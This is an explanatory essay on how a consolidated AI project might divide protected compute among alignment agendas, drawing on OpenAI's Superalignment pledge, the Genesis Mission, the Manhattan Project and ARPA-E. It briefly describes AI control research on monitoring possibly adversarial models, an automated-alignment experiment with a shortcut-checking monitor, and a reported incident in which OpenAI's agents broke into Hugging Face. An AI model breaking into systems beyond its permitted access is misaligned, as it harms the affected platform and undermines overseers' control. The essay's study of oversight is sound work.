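# Who decides which alignment agendas receive protected compute in a consolidated AI project

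## What is being decided, and who could decide it

A consolidated AI project is a single organisation, national or international, that does all or nearly all of the frontier AI development in its territory. "Frontier" means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The project would control a very large stock of AI chips, and its departments would compete for compute, which is time on those chips, measured in chip-hours of a stated type. Some staff would want to use it to train more capable models, and others would want it for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

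Alignment researchers disagree about how to align AI systems. An alignment agenda is a line of research based on a particular view of how to do it, and supporters of one agenda often have a low opinion of another. A minority agenda is one that most of the relevant experts would not fund from a shared budget.

Protected compute is compute set aside for a stated purpose, which other departments cannot take without a formal decision. Without it, alignment research would constantly risk losing its chips to training, which can use almost any amount of compute. The reserve is the whole pool of protected compute, and the allocator is the person, body or rule that divides it among agendas.

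As of October 2026, no consolidated project exists. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other companies build competing frontier models, and plans to merge such work have not been carried out. Evidence on how a merged project would divide its compute is therefore indirect, and comes from published blueprints, experiments by AI companies, and public science programmes that must allocate donated computing.

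### One project or several

People who propose a single project mostly want to stop developers from racing one another. Without a domestic rival, a project would have less reason to skimp on safety. Pooled chips might give it a lead long enough to pause at a dangerous moment, and government-grade security might protect its models from theft. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, weighs these hopes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any economically useful task a person can. It argues that China might speed up in response, that bureaucracy could cancel out the gain from pooled chips, and that competitors also raise each other's safety standards by scrutinising rival systems and publishing safety work. Its greatest concern is concentrated power, because no rival would have both the skill and the motive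 to expose malpractice, and later leaders could reverse any checks the founders wrote down. Its best guess, described as very uncertain, is that centralisation is probably net bad. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a project that several governments sponsor and oversee, because it could slow development at crucial points while keeping any one country from sole control.

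Today, if the leaders of one company reject a researcher's alignment idea, the researcher can take it to another company. After a merger, only one project could support research that needs frontier-scale compute. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends that a US government project give each agenda it pursues its own team, since nobody yet knows which will yield results. That would keep people working on different ideas, but it would not settle how much compute each team gets.

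### What the agendas assume

Five agendas give a sense of how far apart the starting points are.

In alignment post-training, developers take a model that has learned from a large amount of text and train it further towards the behaviour they want. One example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own answers to fit written principles. Alignment post-training assumes that good behaviour in training and testing carries over to untested situations.

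Scalable oversight researchers study how people can use AI systems to judge work too difficult for them to check alone, for instance by having two systems argue opposite sides of a question. They assume that, with the right help, judging an answer stays easier than producing it.

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to learn what produces its answers, and whether a truthful-sounding answer comes from anything like honesty. They are betting that these computations have a structure people can decode, even as models grow.

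AI control researchers suppose that a model may already be working against its developers, and they test monitoring and restrictions against simulated models of that kind. They assume these safeguards can contain a dangerous model long enough to get useful work out of it.

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have a goal and to keep it as the system changes. Many of its supporters think experiments on current models reveal little about far more capable ones, and therefore believe theory has to come first.

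These differences matter for the allocator because supporters of one agenda may give no weight to another's best evidence. Suppose a new training method stops a model from lying on a standard test. A post-training researcher sees progress, while a control researcher asks whether the model recognised the test, so the allocator has no neutral measure for comparing the two agendas.

### Why chip time decides what gets tried

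For most of the field's history, researchers' time was scarce, and an idea that others doubted survived as long as one competent person insisted on working on it. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, are changing that. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic in which agents did all the research work, from reading the literature to training the model.

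They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and obedience to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before any results came in. A monitor, also an AI system, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts such as copying a stronger model's answers. Every approved method then got the same amount of compute, about 30 minutes of training on one H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the score was added to the leaderboard. The agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

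For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not present this as a fair contest. The humans could not revise their proposals after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so part of it is luck. The costs are harder to discount, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher.

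At those prices, ideas are no longer scarce. A project can start more agents whenever it likes, but it doesn't have enough chips to test all their proposals. One failure took 75 chip-hours of training (150 attempts at half an hour each), and the agents need chips to run too. Chen and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow that whoever allocates chip time decides which ideas get tested.

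The agents also tended to choose similar methods. Of their methods against sycophancy, 98 per cent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95 per cent of those against power seeking trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. Without a rule for dividing it, a pool of compute might similarly shift towards the agendas that already have the most papers.

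The crowding apparently does little harm on the scored tests, where agents that explored more widely did no better. In two extra runs, a judge admitted only methods it rated as novel, and the results matched or beat the ordinary runs on the score the agents were optimizing. In open-ended audits afterwards, the novel method did much better against power seeking but worse against sycophancy. These results are weak support for protecting unusual ideas, and nearly all the variety among the methods falls within a single agenda, post-training.

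The experiment covers only failures that people can already score, and it uses small models, though in an early trial a single agent brought an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65 per cent on an alignment audit, against 72 per cent for the released model. Scalable oversight falls outside the experiment because nobody has a reliable test of whether people are judging superhuman work correctly. For research of that kind, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns of compelling results with errors that neither people nor agents notice, leading developers to trust a system they have failed to align. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only when a model works for days, and would take many long runs to observe. An attempt would then use far more than half a chip-hour. An allocator who awards compute for measured progress per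 chip-hour will therefore favour post-training and give little to agendas whose results come slowly or are hard to score, whatever their merits.

### Five separate decisions

An illustration helps to separate the powers involved. Suppose a project has 500 units of compute, protects 100 of them for alignment research, and asks 20 expert evaluators for advice on their use. Somebody still has to settle five things:

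1. how large the reserve is
2. what counts as alignment research
3. which agendas get shares, and how large
4. who can take a share back
5. when a share comes up for renewal

The first decision is how much compute to reserve. A promise about size alone, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 per cent of its compute to its Superalignment team, favours no agenda over another. The reserve's share of total compute can also shrink without anyone cutting the reserve. If the project grows from 500 units to 5,000 and the reserve stays at 100, alignment research's share falls from a fifth to a fiftieth.

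The definition of "alignment research" can matter more than the amount of compute protected for it. In the illustration, engineers use 60 units to make the next commercial model refuse harmful requests. That work could be classed as alignment post-training or as product development. If the project's leaders count it as alignment research, the allocator has only 40 units left to divide.

If a scientific board awards 8 of those units to agent foundations for two years, but the leaders can recall any share at 30 days' notice, the researchers will plan 30-day experiments. Renewal rules also make long-term work insecure, though more slowly. If every share lapses after twelve months unless its holders can show results, an agenda with a three-year horizon loses its share at the first review, even if nobody has voted against it.

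One body can therefore hold one of these powers and lack the rest. A board that only divides the reserve may do so fairly and still control very little, because others relabel the reserve, recall it or let it stagnate. A security office with authority to requisition chips in an emergency could end any agenda, even though it would never choose one. Powers over other matters do not substitute for these. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could approve or block the training of new models, which is different from dividing a reserve.

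### A pledge without a split: the Genesis Mission credits

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to apply AI to scientific research. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and it now spans more than 15 federal agencies. The people running it have to divide limited compute among many claimants, as the leaders of a consolidated AI project would, though it is neither a consolidated project nor an alignment programme.

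On 8 October 2026, at a science summit in Washington, eleven technology companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the Genesis Mission. The White House announced the pledges in a fact sheet, *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*, Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, with six other companies pledging the rest.

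This seems to settle the size of the pool, but only loosely. The number of chip-hours a dollar of credit buys depends on the price the donor sets, and The Vanguard USA reported that the fact sheet contains no valuation method, delivery period or split among the agencies.

Some donors have given partial details of their pledges. NVIDIA (2026) spread its $1 billion pledge over five years and named three purposes: universities, quantum computing, and cloud providers that serve the government. It gave no figure for any of them. Amazon Web Services, according to MeriTalk, will give up to $50 million in credits over three years to federal science agencies and their research partners. Applicants submit proposals and selected projects get the credits, but the published terms in that account do not specify who selects them. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis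 Mission* describes the consortium that is to receive the pledges as a hub where government and industry collaborate through working groups. A working group may well come up with a rule for dividing compute, but creating the group does not establish one.

It is also doubtful that the credits amount to protected compute. The Straits Times, in *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives*, noted that it was unclear how the capacity would be set aside for scientists when cloud companies face high demand and can charge lucrative prices. A credit is a claim on chips that someone else owns, so a scientist holding one may have to wait when demand rises unless the terms specify who gets priority.

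*The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) explains that the order that created the programme assigns and coordinates responsibilities but cannot itself provide new funding or legal authority. The president could direct agencies to build a shared computing platform, but he still depended on others, including Congress, for new money.

### The candidates, and how to compare them

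Five kinds of allocator could divide a reserve. Project leadership could do it, as executives of AI companies do now. An independent scientific board would be made up of experts whom the leaders cannot overrule on matters in its charge. In an international project, nominees of the member states would decide, whether the project followed the Intelsat-style treaty (named after the satellite consortium) or the blueprint for a "CERN for AI" (named after the European physics laboratory). Under external peer review, researchers outside the project would score each proposal, as referees score grant applications. A fixed formula, such as equal shares or a lottery among eligible agendas, would leave nobody any discretion once the project adopted it.

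The first thing to ask about any allocator is how easily it could be captured, meaning that it would serve one interest or school of thought instead of its purpose. In the illustration, suppose 12 of the 20 evaluators made their careers in interpretability, and interpretability gets 70 of the 100 units. The cause could be capture, or it could be sound judgement, since people tend to work on what they think will succeed. If the results disappoint for two years and the share is still 70, capture becomes the more likely explanation. Commercial interests can also capture an allocator, as when leaders count product work against the reserve.

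Legitimacy is the acceptance, by those who supply the resources or are affected by the decision, that the allocator has the right to make it. A country that supplies a fifth of the chips but has no say in their use may refuse to accept even an excellent allocation, and it can withdraw its chips. Researchers who lose in a lottery may accept an outcome that no expert would defend, provided they agreed to the lottery beforehand. An allocator can therefore have legitimacy while knowing very little about alignment.

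Expertise here means the ability to tell promising research from unpromising research better than chance or a layperson could. One could measure it by giving evaluators old proposals with the outcomes hidden and checking whether their favourites did better than a random pick. Years in the field are a poor proxy. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, on three of the seven failures no human proposal both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. The team also started 30 agent runs from a researcher's idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. These researchers had one attempt each and were proposing ideas rather than judging other people's, so the results are weak evidence of how well they would evaluate proposals. The results are still a reason to test for expertise before relying on it.

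Adding more experts helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of the 20 evaluators in the illustration has a 30 per cent chance of misjudging a given agenda, and they err independently, the chance that 11 or more are wrong at once is under 2 per cent. If they all learned the same mistaken assumption, they are all wrong together, and the chance is 30 per cent again. Mistakes that evaluators make together because they share training, employers or assumptions are called correlated errors. Real panels fall somewhere between these two cases. How correlated a panel's errors are matters a great deal for a minority agenda, because 14 refusals out of 20 could carry as much evidence as 14 separate judgements or little more than one.

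## Project leadership as the allocator

Project leaders can divide compute without anyone else's agreement, so one person's mistake can decide the whole allocation. A consolidated project that inherited the staff and habits of today's AI companies would probably start this way. The best-known case of leaders dividing compute between alignment research and other work involved OpenAI's Superalignment team, which lasted less than a year.

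### Budgets and the requests between them

Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI gave its teams compute through a regular budget, which it reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could request "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for a new project, and senior executives decided whether to grant it.

When project leadership allocates compute, how much a team gets depends heavily on who argues for it. A product team can point to waiting customers, but an alignment team often has only an experiment that might matter for future models. It therefore needs an executive with enough standing to win the argument on its behalf.

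Leaders can also change an agenda without deciding to, by refusing requests for more compute. Suppose they control the reserve of 100 units and give a scalable oversight group 10 of them for a quarter. In the fourth week the group gets a promising result, and the obvious next experiment needs 15 units. The group can wait about nine weeks for the next budget or ask for more now. If the leaders refuse, the group keeps its 10 units and the agenda officially continues, but the researchers learn to propose only experiments that fit within that budget.

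### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, was to lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people, and planned to do this by building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Leike said on social media that this was "not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023).

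In the announcement, the company dedicated the 20 per cent of compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem but said that many other teams would contribute. The figure could therefore be the team's budget or a total for several teams.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 per cent. Its compute came through the ordinary quarterly budget, and one of them said nobody had ever explained how to calculate the promised share. Executives routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the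 shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

In November 2023 Sutskever, an OpenAI board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled and Altman returned within days. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, although he remained formally employed until May. Kahn's sources said he had been the only member of the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute.

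They disagreed about how much his absence explained. Five backed Leike's complaint that compute had become harder to get, and said this began with the fight over Altman. Another said the problems had been there from the start. Neither account gives much reason to rely on a sponsor. If the five are right, a public promise lost much of its value when one executive fell out with another, and if the sixth is right, even a co-founder with a board seat couldn't obtain the compute his company had announced.

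In May 2024, OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, Leike resigned two days later, and the company told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

Most of this account rests on unnamed people who knew the team's side. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment. The sources said they feared for their jobs or their equity. At the time, OpenAI's separation agreements allowed it to take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this provision and that the company had never enforced it. Leike described a shortage in posts under his own name, but he gave no figures. It is also unclear why the executives refused the requests. They may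 have wanted the chips for products or training, or thought the proposed experiments were poor.

There is also a case for the reorganisation. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them isolated. Alignment researchers who work alongside the people training the next model may influence it more than a separate team could. But Holmes also thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

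### What happened to the 20 per cent

OpenAI reaffirmed the commitment after the team ended, but described it more broadly. In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to "research on AI safety", as the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) put it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that it would, over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The next day, in a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), Altman described the commitment as at least 20 per cent for "safety efforts across the entire company" and presented this as what OpenAI had said all along.

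The original text only partly fits that description. OpenAI did write that it expected many teams to contribute, but to superintelligence alignment specifically, and it described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. If those efforts now count towards the 20 per cent, the company could keep its promise while devoting very little compute to superintelligence alignment.

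Outsiders have few ways to check how leadership allocates compute. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke tried to estimate how much three companies prioritize safety by having an AI model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 from Anthropic and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The safety share seemed to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that the count missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes alignment work, and that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. The safety share of publications is therefore weak evidence of how much compute safety research receives.

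In August 2026, OpenAI gave a second 20 per cent figure, which is easy to confuse with the first. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company expanded the automated monitoring of its most capable models. It estimated that this would take compute equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored (the compute used to run models rather than train them). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that the company did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. The monitoring is an ongoing requirement of using dangerous models. It may be a good use of compute, but it gives no alignment agenda any compute to test new ideas.

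### What leaders do well

The same incident shows an advantage of having leaders allocate compute. OpenAI's executives paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models they meant to deploy while staff tightened the research environments. OpenAI cited the pause in September 2026 as evidence that it would slow or stop development when it could not make a system safe enough. Leaders who can stop a training run can also give its chips to an alignment team the same afternoon, while a committee might need weeks to meet and agree.

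Leaders also see results that nobody else is allowed to see. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, a February 2026 announcement of funding for outside researchers, argued that frontier companies are uniquely placed to do alignment work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the argument is hard to dismiss. If an interpretability team proposed to investigate strange behaviour in an unreleased model, an outside reviewer without clearance could not learn what the behaviour was.

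A third advantage is clear responsibility. If one director allocates the compute, everyone knows whom to blame for a bad allocation. Responsibility was less clear in the Superalignment case, because the executive who delivered the refusals of compute had not made those decisions alone. To gain this advantage, a project would have to record who made each decision and why.

### The Manhattan Project's parallel methods

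People who trust strong leaders with uncertain research often cite the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves directed it, and Robert Oppenheimer ran its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) traces how they managed several competing methods at once.

The project first needed fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. It could separate the rare isotope uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, or make plutonium in reactors. By 1941 scientists had identified seven ways to separate uranium but had proved none at scale. James Conant, a senior science adviser, warned in 1942 that by dropping a method too early they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The leaders soon dropped some methods, but they still built plants for both electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion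 while the plutonium work continued. Groves's rule was that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both, since time mattered more than money.

Los Alamos treated bomb designs the same way. The favoured design was the gun, which fires one piece of fissile material into another. Oppenheimer also assigned a small group to implosion, in which explosives crush a plutonium core from all sides, and an even smaller group to the hydrogen bomb, which nobody expected to be ready during the war.

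In April 1944 the first plutonium from a reactor reached Los Alamos. Its atoms split spontaneously at five times the rate of those in earlier samples, so a plutonium gun would go off too early and fizzle. Tests up to July confirmed the result. Within two weeks Oppenheimer had reorganised the whole laboratory around implosion, though some scientists still doubted it could work. When he closed the plutonium gun programme, he kept its essential people and equipment for a month in case the measurements were wrong. The bomb the project tested in July 1945 used implosion.

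Uranium separation was also in trouble by then, and a third method, thermal diffusion, helped to rescue it. The leaders had rejected this method at the beginning, but the physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on it independently for the US Navy. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it to enrich uranium slightly before the other plants refined it further. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. The three methods had begun as rivals but became successive stages of one process.

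Lenfle concludes that this required a powerful central management that could see all the methods, move people between them and bring back one it had rejected. That is an argument for letting project leaders allocate compute, and the implosion group is a strong example of a second-choice idea surviving until the project needed it. Thermal diffusion is evidence against it, because that method survived when another organisation, outside the leaders' control, kept funding it. A consolidated AI project would have no second funder unless it deliberately kept one.

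Other differences weaken the comparison. Groves had almost unlimited resources and could often avoid choosing, but leaders with 100 units to divide must choose. He also had unambiguous evidence. Physicists of every school had to accept the measured rate of plutonium's decay, whereas supporters of different alignment agendas disagree about what would count as a good result. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, concluded in the 1950s that a project gains little from more than three or four parallel attempts, but they were studying tasks in which one success is enough. An AI project may need several agendas to succeed together, as the uranium plants did.

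Most importantly, every method in the Manhattan Project, including implosion, was a way to build the bomb its leaders wanted. An alignment agenda may instead produce evidence that the next model should be delayed, and leaders who would happily fund five routes to a goal could be much less willing to fund research that might give them a reason to stop.

### The Hubble Deep Field

The director of the Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs the Hubble Space Telescope's science programme, has a more limited form of discretion. Committees of astronomers award most of the telescope's observing time, but the director may award up to a tenth. In December 1995 the director, Robert Williams, used part of his share to point the telescope for ten days at a patch of sky that looked nearly empty, which produced one of astronomy's most famous images.

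Some distinguished colleagues thought this was a poor use of the telescope's time. John Bahcall, who had done much to get the telescope built, expected very long exposures to add little to what astronomers already knew about distant galaxies. The image showed about 3,000 galaxies, many of them far younger than any that astronomers had studied in such detail. Williams released the data to everyone within weeks, and astronomers at other observatories soon observed the same patch of sky.

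One success can't show how often directors' hunches turn out to be right, since failed ones rarely become famous. The conditions Williams worked under are more instructive. He controlled only a tenth of the telescope's time, which limited how much a mistake could waste, and he didn't have to convince the sceptics first. His decision was also easy to judge afterwards, because everyone could see the picture. The leaders of a secret AI project could easily adopt a similar limit, but sceptics might have to take the results on trust.

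### Programme directors

Leaders can also delegate their discretion. DARPA, the US military's research agency, hires scientists and engineers for short terms and lets them choose projects without having to follow outside reviewers' advice. Congress set up ARPA-E, an agency for energy technology, on the same model. The blueprint for a "CERN for AI" also provides for programme directors.

An ARPA-E programme director designs a programme around a technical target, such as a much cheaper car battery, and the agency invites proposals. Outside experts score and comment on the proposals, and applicants can reply. The programme director then recommends which to fund, and the agency's head, who makes the formal decision, nearly always agrees. Programme directors serve for about three years, so they have little to gain from building a record of safe choices.

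ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores but does not require anyone to follow them, so its records show how discretion affects which proposals are selected. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, analysed 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31 per cent. Proposals received an average of three reviews, scored from 1 to 5.

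They first worked out what reviewers alone would have funded. The battery programme, for example, funded nine of 74 proposals, so they marked the nine with the highest average scores. Any funded proposal outside that group counted as "promoted", because it owed its place to the programme director. Of 165 completed projects, 55 per cent were promoted. If the scores had made no difference, the figure would have been about 69 per cent, so the programme directors paid some attention to the reviewers.

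Goldstein and Kearney also estimated how the scores related to a proposal's chance of selection within its programme. Among proposals with the same average score, those that divided the reviewers were more likely to be selected. Each extra point of standard deviation, which measures the spread of the scores, was associated with a chance about 14 percentage points higher. A high top score helped, but a low bottom score made no detectable difference once they accounted for the top score. Programme directors seem to have looked for strong support from at least one reviewer and ignored the reviewers who scored the proposal poorly. When Goldstein and Kearney excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews, the result for disagreement was no longer statistically significant, but the result for top scores held up.

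Suppose all 20 evaluators give one agenda a 3, while a second agenda gets a 5 from six of them and a 1 from the other 14, for an average of 2.2. On Goldstein and Kearney's estimates, the lower average reduces the second agenda's chance of selection by about 20 percentage points and the disagreement raises it by about 25, so it comes out slightly ahead. If only one evaluator gives it a 5 and the other 19 give it a 1, it falls about 33 points behind. These figures are very rough because they extrapolate from panels of about three people to an extreme split among 20. Still, they suggest that ARPA-type discretion helps an agenda with a committed minority behind it but does little for one with a single supporter.

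The promoted projects did about as well as the others at producing publications, patent applications and commercial progress such as private investment. They did worse in two of 15 comparisons. Projects chosen despite a low minimum score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, and there was weaker evidence that they were less likely to produce any of these outputs. The comparison leaves out proposals that reviewers liked but programme directors rejected, because the agency did not fund them, so it cannot show that the directors chose better than the reviewers would have. The paper had not been peer reviewed, its outcomes cover only the first few years, and its authors warn that the link between scores and selection is a correlation.

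Interviews with the agency's staff give another reason to expect programme directors to protect variety. The typical reviewer saw six proposals, while a programme director saw them all and could choose several different approaches to one target. A reviewer might correctly judge an agenda the weakest of the six without knowing that it is the only one of its kind.

US national laboratories have a related scheme in which each lab chooses some of its own early-stage research. *Lab-Directed R&D at the National Labs* (2025), by IFP, a think tank that favours the scheme, credits it with early work that led to a Nobel Prize. As with the Deep Field, citing successes doesn't show how often such choices fail.

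A consolidated project could use programme directors to restore some of the choice that a merger takes away. If five directors each had 20 of the 100 units and could fund any agenda, a researcher rejected by one could try the other four. This would work only if the directors had different views about which agendas to fund. If project leaders appoint all five and can dismiss them, the directors may all share the leaders' views.

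### Capture, legitimacy and expertise

Capture is the most serious weakness of leadership as an allocator. The people who divide the reserve are also responsible for releasing the next model on time, and each chip they give to alignment research is one they can't use to meet that deadline. Capture doesn't require bad faith, because an executive who sincerely believes the next model is urgent will find good reasons every quarter to postpone an alignment experiment.

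Leaders can also favour one school of alignment research over another. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described their approach to safety in a joint post. Kahn read it as a shift towards testing the models under development and away from theoretical work on making future ones safe. Altman and Brockman may have been right, but such a shift would still disadvantage a theoretical agenda such as agent foundations. Under a single leadership, one such decision could set research priorities for the whole field.

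The legitimacy of a leader's decision depends partly on whether others agreed to give the leader that power. Astronomers who disliked Williams's choice had reason to accept it, because they knew beforehand that a tenth of the telescope time was his to allocate. ARPA-E's programme directors work for an agency that is required by law to take on high-risk research. OpenAI's executives had the authority to set budgets, but they had also publicly promised a share of compute, and their refusals seemed to the team to breach that promise. Leaders probably keep more trust if they say openly that they will decide than if they announce a share and then use their own discretion anyway.

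Project leaders ought to rank highest on expertise, since they know the most about the systems in question, but there is little evidence that they choose well. The Manhattan Project and the Deep Field are weak evidence because people remember them for having succeeded. The ARPA-E study found that programme directors' unusual choices were roughly as productive as the rest, which is reassuring but doesn't demonstrate skill. ARPA-E also hires its programme directors for their technical knowledge, whereas the head of a national AI project might be a general or a former minister, who would depend on a scientific director and could easily pick the wrong one.

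### Whether a merger would ease the pressure

One hopeful reading is that competition caused the trouble at OpenAI. Leike blamed the focus on products, and a company with rivals has to release products. On this reading, the leaders of a project without rivals could be patient and would have no reason to deprive alignment research of compute.

The Manhattan Project had no domestic rival either. Its leaders feared that Germany would get the bomb first, so they skipped the pilot phase and went straight from research to full-scale plants. Groves later wrote that they never had time to wait for proof of one step before taking the next. An AI project run that way would train its next model before anyone had shown that the last one was safe. A national project would still have foreign rivals, and if the merger led China to speed up, as Forethought thinks possible, its deadlines could be tighter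 than before.

Politics would remain after a merger. By most accounts, the Superalignment team suffered because its sponsor lost a boardroom fight, which had little to do with market competition. In a government project, the sponsor might be an official who leaves after an election, or a scientist who has annoyed a minister. The consequences would also be worse, because researchers could no longer move to a competing lab. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning from OpenAI and continued his research there.

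A consolidated project would probably relieve the commercial pressure on alignment compute, but perhaps only that. The rest of the pressure comes from letting leaders who face a deadline refuse requests for compute. The 20 per cent of compute that OpenAI promised its alignment team was never protected, because the team had to request its chips every quarter like everyone else. A reserve that leaders could not reopen at each budget would have helped the team more than the disappearance of OpenAI's competitors.

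## An independent scientific board

Someone other than the project's leaders has to divide the reserved compute, or the leaders could reopen the decision at every budget. One option is an independent board of perhaps five to ten alignment experts. No AI company is known to have given such a board control of its compute, so the evidence comes from nuclear regulation, physics and research funding.

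### What makes a board independent

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing the board of a US government AI project through a procedure similar to the one used for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members to the nuclear board with the Senate's approval. No more than three may belong to one party, and the law requires all of them to be respected experts in nuclear safety. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose. This kind of procedure would make it harder for one official to fill the AI project's board with allies. The party limit would do less to ensure a range of views on alignment research, because members of different parties can favor the same agenda, such as interpretability.

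The power to remove members matters just as much. If the head of the project can dismiss anyone who votes to give 8 units to agent foundations, the threat alone may keep members from voting that way. For 90 years, the US Congress could guard against this by setting up a commission whose members the president could remove only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court overturned that arrangement on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about two members of the Federal Trade Commission whom President Trump had fired. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect the members of any commission that wields executive power. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct historical tradition, which a new AI board would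 not have.

The ruling may make a US project choose between giving the board more power and protecting its members from dismissal by the president. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the court left room for protecting an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". A purely advisory board might qualify, but one with binding authority over a government project might not. The court's examples of executive power, such as regulating companies and suing them, all concern private parties. A lawyer could argue that dividing the government's own chips is different, though no court has settled that question. Hastings-Woodhouse published her design in September 2025, before the ruling.

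Congress could still require a quorum, or a supermajority for certain votes, as the Congressional Research Service points out. But with a quorum rule, a president could stop the board from acting by dismissing enough members. The charter would have to provide for that, for example by letting every agenda keep its existing share of compute until the board could meet again. The dismissals would then gain the project's leaders little, whereas they would get all of the protected compute if it went back to the general pool.

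Long terms without reappointment give members the least reason to please anyone, but they also keep the same opinions dominant for longer. Members of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee serve three-year terms, renewable once, and the sitting members recommend new ones. This way of choosing members helps keep politics out, but it could also let a school of thought that had won a majority keep it indefinitely.

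Outside income would be hard to police in a merged field. A board member may own shares in a chip company or hope for a job at the project. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the project to have drafted in many, perhaps most, of the AI companies' employees, and would look for board members at independent organisations such as METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both commissioned work from METR, and Redwood is closely associated with AI control. Excluding everyone with a financial or intellectual stake might leave nobody who understood the research.

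Board members need to see secret results. Hastings-Woodhouse would give them the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors have, and let them demand reports from technical teams. That access requires security clearance, so the agency that grants clearances could keep a critic off the board without giving a reason.

### Advice and binding decisions

Most scientific boards only advise, like the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute. An advisory board lets leaders act quickly and keeps them responsible for the result, but they can also use it to deflect criticism. In 1945 a panel of four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which was considering how the United States should use the atomic bomb. The physicists were not full members of the committee, and their advice was not binding. Hastings-Woodhouse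 notes that the government set up the panel partly to appease worried scientists, and that many Manhattan Project scientists disagreed with the panel's conclusion that the bomb should be used on Japan.

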